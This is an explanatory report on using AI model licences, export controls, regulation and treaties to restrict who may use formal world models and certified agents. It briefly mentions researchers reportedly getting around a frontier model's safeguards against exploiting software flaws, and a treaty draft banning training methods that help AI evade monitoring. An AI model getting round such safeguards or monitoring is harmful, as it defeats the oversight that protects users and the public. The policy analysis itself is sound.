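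NVIDIA's Cosmos models are learned world models for training robots and self-driving cars. The licence for earlier versions (NVIDIA, 2025) has a term close to what a safety project would want. It automatically ends the rights of users who bypass or weaken a safety guardrail without replacing it with a substantially similar one that suits their purpose.

The current version, Cosmos 3, has no such term. It comes under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation (NVIDIA, *LLM Info*, 2026). The full text, given in Dolan's *For Approval* (2026), sets no limits on use, but it ends the rights of users who sue over patents or copyright in the model. The guardrail is still on by default, but it is a setting in each request in the sample code on the model's page (NVIDIA, *Cosmos 3*, 2026), so people who run their own copy can presumably switch it off. The guardrail only filters harmful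 text and video and blurs faces, so it wouldn't check what a robot trained in Cosmos will do.

The Linux Foundation (2026) reports that NVIDIA said it wanted a simpler, more consistent standard for open models. NVIDIA has plenty of money for lawyers and still decided it could do without the old clause, though this doesn't show that the clause failed.

Meta's Code World Model is a language model for writing code and reasoning about it. Meta published the accompanying code under a permissive licence, but the *Code World Model License* (2025) limits the weights and their outputs to noncommercial research. It also bans uses such as malware, military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. These terms would forbid a power company from using even a fully certified agent to operate critical infrastructure, but they might allow a laboratory to train reckless agents purely for research.

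| Licence | Limits on use | Removing a safeguard | Sharing a modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | None | Allowed | Own terms, with the original notices |
| RAIL | Listed harmful uses | Varies | Should keep the same limits |
| Earlier Cosmos licence | NVIDIA's ethics terms | Ends the user's rights without a similar replacement | Own terms, if consistent with the licence |
| OpenMDW-1.1 (Cosmos 3) | None | Allowed | Own terms, with the original notices |
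| Code World Model | Noncommercial research, minus banned uses | No term | Same licence only |

Meta's case for releasing the weights of Code World Model depended more on a risk assessment than on the licence. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with three other open models on tests of hacking and of chemical and biological knowledge. In the report's May 2026 version, Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta therefore judged that release would add little to the risk from models people could already download.

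The team didn't test what happens when someone retrains the model to cause harm, because it assumed malicious users wouldn't be experts in building language models. It also didn't ask whether the release would help other developers build better agents. An assessment of a formal world model would have to cover both.

### A clause for certified agents

The obvious clause would ban training agents that lack a certificate. But no agent can get a certificate until someone has trained it, so the limit has to apply to what happens after training. In plain words, the clause might be:

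> You may train agents in this model. You may not use such an agent outside a simulation until the published checker has accepted a certificate for it, based on unmodified copies of this model and the attached specification. You must enter the certificate in the public register. You may not use this model, or data made with it, to train AI systems for other purposes. Anyone who receives the model, a modified version or a trained agent from you must accept these terms. If you break them, your rights end unless you correct the breach within 30 days.

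Without the words "both unchanged", a user could delete the storms from the water tank model, or write a specification that every agent meets, and get a worthless certificate. Anyone can check the register for an agent that is running a real plant, so some breaches are visible.

The ban on other purposes is meant to limit acceleration. Without it, a company could use the plant model to generate millions of practice problems for a general AI model that never controls a plant. The 30 days should reassure businesses that fear losing their rights suddenly. Pamela Chestek, an open-source lawyer, objected even to OpenMDW-1.1 because of "the potential for termination at the licensor's whim".

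### A university, a competitor and an anonymous developer

A university would probably comply with the licence, because its agents would rarely leave the simulation and it has a reputation to protect. Its main difficulty might be combining the world model with software under the GPL, an open-source licence that forbids adding restrictions to programs built from GPL code. Researchers who merged the model into a GPL simulator couldn't legally share the result.

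A competing laboratory would find it hard to sell an uncertified plant controller openly, because customers could check the register. The ban on other purposes is much harder to enforce. Data from the plant model might make up a thousandth of a company's chatbot training data and leave no visible trace in the finished product. The owner would probably learn of this use only from a whistleblower or documents in a lawsuit. The laboratory could also avoid the licence legally by writing its own model from the same facts.

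McDuff and colleagues suggest technical aids such as fingerprints and watermarks, which can help trace a model or its outputs. These help less with a world model, because an agent trained in one doesn't contain a copy of it. Mapmakers have caught copyists by adding streets that don't exist, but adding an imaginary valve to a model that has to support safety proofs is a bad idea.

If an anonymous developer abroad downloaded the model from a site that left out the licence, the owner can't show that the developer accepted the terms, and doesn't know whom to sue or where. The owner can still ask websites to delete their copies. Meta tried this in 2023 with unofficial copies of its Llama model. Henderson and Lemley say it eventually gave up as copies spread and people contested the requests.

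A consortium would also have to decide who can sue. If 20 institutes each write part of a model, each may own only its own part. They would need to transfer their rights to one body, fund its lawsuits and agree on a court. NVIDIA's earlier Cosmos licence and Meta's licence both specify courts in California, where the two companies are based, but British and Chinese partners might find it harder to agree on one. People who live near a plant normally couldn't sue over the licence, because they aren't parties to it.

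A signed contract with each partner would be stronger than a public licence, because the partner has clearly accepted it and it can include inspections and a fixed penalty. But like other contracts, it doesn't bind a stranger who gets a leaked copy.

### Do people follow these licences?

Licences that limit use are fairly common. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues reported in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. Their 2025 study found such licences on 12.1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, and open-source licences on 61.5%. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the site's 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a use policy.

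Licence restrictions often disappear when people build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into applications on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 35.5% of these moves from model to application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Zhou, Xu and Ye, 2026) followed chains of models built from other models. Public evidence of a restriction halved every 1.31 steps along the chain, so only about a fifth would remain after three steps. Beyond seven steps, at least 80% of models had too little evidence to show whether a restriction applied.

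Even easy licence conditions often go unmet. Permissive licences require little more than including a copy of the licence and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 major organisations, including Google and Microsoft, and found that only 7 included both.

These studies measure missing licence information, not harmful use. A developer who forgets to copy a licence may still use the model responsibly. But people can't follow a clause they never see, so the clause for certified agents would have to be included with every copy and modified version.

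As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, despite clear misuse. OpenAI banned an account used to imitate a US presidential candidate with its model, but a ban works only when people need an account to use the model. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website owners over sexual images made with modified open models, but under state law rather than the models' licences.

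### The open-source objection

Open-source developers object in principle to limits on use, because they want everyone to be free to run software for any purpose, study it, and share it with or without changes. Under the Open Source Definition, the movement's standard for licences, a licence can't exclude any field of work. A world model released with the clause above therefore wouldn't qualify as open source, and some volunteers might refuse to work on it.

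Use limits can also silence critics. While researchers were testing whether Midjourney's image models reproduced copyrighted work, the company's terms threatened to pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Midjourney removed the threat after the researchers complained. The clause for certified agents should hinder critics less, because researchers could still train unsafe agents in simulation to expose flaws in the checker. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid.

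*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues that licences can complement legislation by creating and enforcing norms. A large company has assets to lose, and its lawyers are likely to read the terms before its engineers build a product. Licence terms can also affect what governments recommend. McDuff and colleagues cite PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, which prefers highly open models whose licences don't allow unethical use.

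This is a good argument for limits on deployment, since plants and grids mostly belong to organisations that a court can reach. It is a much weaker argument for limits on acceleration, because a company can use a world model to improve its next AI system without anyone outside finding out.

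## Can export controls, regulation or a treaty limit use to approved parties?

Unlike a licence, which binds only the people who accept it, a law applies to everyone in the country that passes it. This is why a reader asked in 2023 whether regulation would keep outsiders from using the consortium's model. No current law seems to do this for formal world models. Governments have strong powers over technology that its owners keep private, but those powers are much weaker once anyone can download it.

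### When publishing is easier than sharing

Export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Part 734* exempts information that is public and can be passed on without restriction, including files posted on an open website. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which gives the rule in full, also lets researchers send an unpublished dataset, formula or algorithm to a journal or a foreign co-author if they intend it to become public once accepted. The exemption does not cover some encryption software and files for making guns.

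BIS also exempts the results of *fundamental research*, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and haven't agreed to keep secret for commercial or national-security reasons. A team loses the exemption if it decides to restrict a result. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, tells its researchers that they also lose it if they accept limits on which nationalities can join the team. A consortium that showed its domain models only to engineers from member countries would lose the exemption for both reasons.

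Even a safety review can end the exemption. A sponsor may check a paper for the sponsor's confidential data, and an institution may briefly delay one to protect a patent. BIS also accepts voluntary review by the US government. But none of these allowances covers a consortium's own board that can block a paper because the result is dangerous. If ARIA's planned secret organisation had been American, its release process would have brought its research under export control.

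American export law can make it harder to share a sensitive model with selected people than to publish it. Suppose a US institute has a model of a chemical plant, with technical details that need a licence for China. The institute needs a licence to email the model to a Chinese partner, or to show it to a Chinese engineer visiting its US office, which the law calls a *deemed export*. But if the institute posts the same file on its website, the exemption for published information applies and the partner can download it.

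The effect is smaller for ordinary models, because most technology under the rules doesn't need a licence. Anything under the rules but not on the Commerce Control List falls into a residual category called EAR99, which exporters can send to most countries without a licence. Publishing also isn't always an easy way to avoid the rules. If a company lends researchers its confidential valve data, the data stays under the rules even if the project counts as fundamental research. A model of a nuclear reactor or a missile may also fall under other departments' rules.

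European rules are stricter for authors. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation exempts technology "in the public domain", and Britain kept a similar exemption after leaving the EU, but both apply only to information that is already public. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send a journal his paper on making bird flu spread between ferrets. He applied under protest and got one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

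The EU and Britain also exempt "basic scientific research", which they define as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical goal. This definition doesn't depend on whether the work is kept secret or shared openly. The mathematics behind certificates might qualify, but a model of a working chemical plant probably wouldn't.

| What a project does with a controlled model | US rules | EU and UK rules |
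|---|---|---|
| Posts it online | Exempt | Exempt once public, but posting it may need a licence |
| Sends a draft to a foreign co-author, intending to publish | Exempt | May need a licence |
| Sends it privately to a partner in a rival country | May need a licence | May need a licence |
| Shows it to a foreign engineer at home | Counts as an export | Usually doesn't count as an export |

### Is a formal world model on a control list?

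None of these lists appears to name formal world models or general methods for training agents. Whether a model is controlled depends on the technical knowledge it contains. A model of a household battery would normally be EAR99, but one that describes how to run equipment for making certain toxic chemicals could need a licence.

The nearest thing to a general control on AI models no longer exists. In January 2025 BIS created a category for the weights of certain advanced models. It covered only closed-weight models, so even then a developer could publish weights freely. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule abolished the category on 19 November 2026.

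BIS could quickly add a method for training certifiable policies to its export control list. It has a temporary category for technology it hasn't yet classified, which it used in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. But listing the method would do little if it were already public.

A consortium based outside the US can also come under US rules if a US partner contributes controlled technology. For most destinations, the rules apply when that contribution is more than 25% of the combined technology's value. The threshold is 10% for a few countries such as Cuba and Iran, and for some technologies any contribution is enough. It is unclear how to value one institute's equations as a share of a joint model.

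### The orders to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government restricted an AI system to approved parties. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stop users from finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice. Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls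 on a particular frontier model.

This is fairly close to what the reader asked about in 2023. It worked because customers used the models through a service that Anthropic could switch off. A government could give a consortium's query service a similar list of approved users, but the list wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, and may win. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no code or technology. Mondaq points out that a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS doesn't have that power yet. If the government wins, an American institute that answers queries about a world model might need licences for its foreign partners even though they never get a copy.

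### Controlling chips instead of knowledge

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as another break with BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power isn't an export.

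A control of this kind could let everyone read a world model while limiting who can train large agents in it. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A developer limited to that many chips would be delayed, but not for very long. If an H100 were as fast as the Google chips that trained AlphaProof, repeating AlphaProof's main training on 760 H100s would take about three and a half months instead of 20 days.

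The rule also doesn't restrict small agents, such as cruise controllers, because they need far less computing power. China makes its own AI chips. A company outside the listed countries can train whatever it likes, with or without a certificate, so chip controls restrict access by country rather than by how safe the use is.

### Laws about deployment

The EU AI Act mostly regulates what companies sell or put into use. It exempts AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and it also exempts research on other systems before they reach the market. A formal world model may not count as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems based only on human-written rules. A model that includes a neural network's approximation of the chemistry is harder to classify.

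The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless their use is prohibited, high-risk or subject to certain transparency duties. An AI controller that serves as a safety component of an electricity grid is high-risk, so its developer would have to manage its risks, document it and allow for human oversight, even if the world model it was trained in was free. But the Act doesn't require a formal certificate or restrict who may use the world model.

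The EU's AI Act was only partly in force in late 2026. The EU had postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as power grids, from August 2026 to December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. Developers who publish such a model's weights under an open licence can skip some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. None of these rules would stop a project from publishing a plant model or a training algorithm.

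American AI laws have similar gaps. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety plans or transparency reports and to report serious incidents. New York's version, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers of very large models. Publishing a simulator doesn't bring a university under either law. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government.

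Some older American laws do restrict publication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes several as precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid patent applicants from publishing or using their inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of such orders about cryptography. So an American team that applied to patent a new training method could, in principle, lose the right to publish it.

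It is unclear how far these powers go. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. A ban on publishing a plant model would be much harder to defend than one on publishing a bomb design. Secrecy laws are also a poor fit for a multilateral project, since they would keep the model from foreign partners too.

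### A treaty that bans some research

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, want to use such powers far more widely. They drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. They think that could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also require groups of more than 16 H100 chips to be in monitored facilities.

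Such limits stop working if algorithms keep improving. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years it would be 27 times lower, so the same chips could reach in 27 days a capability that now takes them two years. If it fell 16-fold a year, as MIRI's post on catch-up progress reports, they could do so in 46 days after only one year.

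The treaty therefore restricts research too. It covers work that would significantly increase general-purpose capabilities or greatly reduce the computing needed for them, training methods that make it easier to avoid monitoring, and better AI chips. A research controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members couldn't allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research. An executive council would sit above the division, and its only members at first would be the US and China, so a British project could have its main method banned by a body in which Britain had little say.

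A model of a chemical plant would probably be legal, because the draft encourages research on specific applications, including industrial automation. It could well restrict a training method that works in any environment, or a toolkit that makes general AI systems much better at formal reasoning. Formal world models also draw heavily on older approaches to AI based on explicit rules and logic, which Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict if those approaches start to look like a route to superintelligence.

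Detection would depend largely on people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum and money. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest secret research.

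They concede that a few people with a new approach and ordinary computers could escape notice. This matters for certified training, where many experiments are small. A researcher could use a desktop machine to develop a better way to train controllers and pass it on in a conversation.

A government could use these powers to control its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would be accepting censorship of a whole field for an uncertain benefit. Scher and colleagues also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. As a first step, they suggest transparency and confidence-building measures between countries.

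### A single international laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a highly secure laboratory that its member states would support jointly. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and members would share the benefits. This is the closest proposal to a law that reserves a shared model for its builders. But the ban would cover only advanced general-purpose AI, not narrow systems, so an outsider could probably still use a leaked plant model to train a plant controller. The paper also leaves open how members would enforce the ban and whether it is politically feasible.

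Scher and colleagues doubt that a joint project would be safe now, since nobody, including an international body, knows how to align superintelligence. They would consider a globally monitored project later, once safety research had a record of success. A laboratory with sole rights to advanced AI would also be an obvious target for spies, and its members would have to trust one another with the world's most valuable technology.

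### The calls for a slower pace

Calls in 2026 to slow AI down focused mostly on companies. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps limits what researchers may publish. But coordination would be harder if a published method let companies outside the agreement catch up.

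The US and China began talks on AI risk the same month, after a summit in Washington. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again in November. Before that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports.

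Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* didn't expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive AI rules. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel there that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Shared testing methods could still help a project that wants rivals to accept each other's certificates. But a treaty that reserves world models for approved parties would require both governments to agree on who those parties are, and Trump has said he doesn't want to share America's lead in AI with China.
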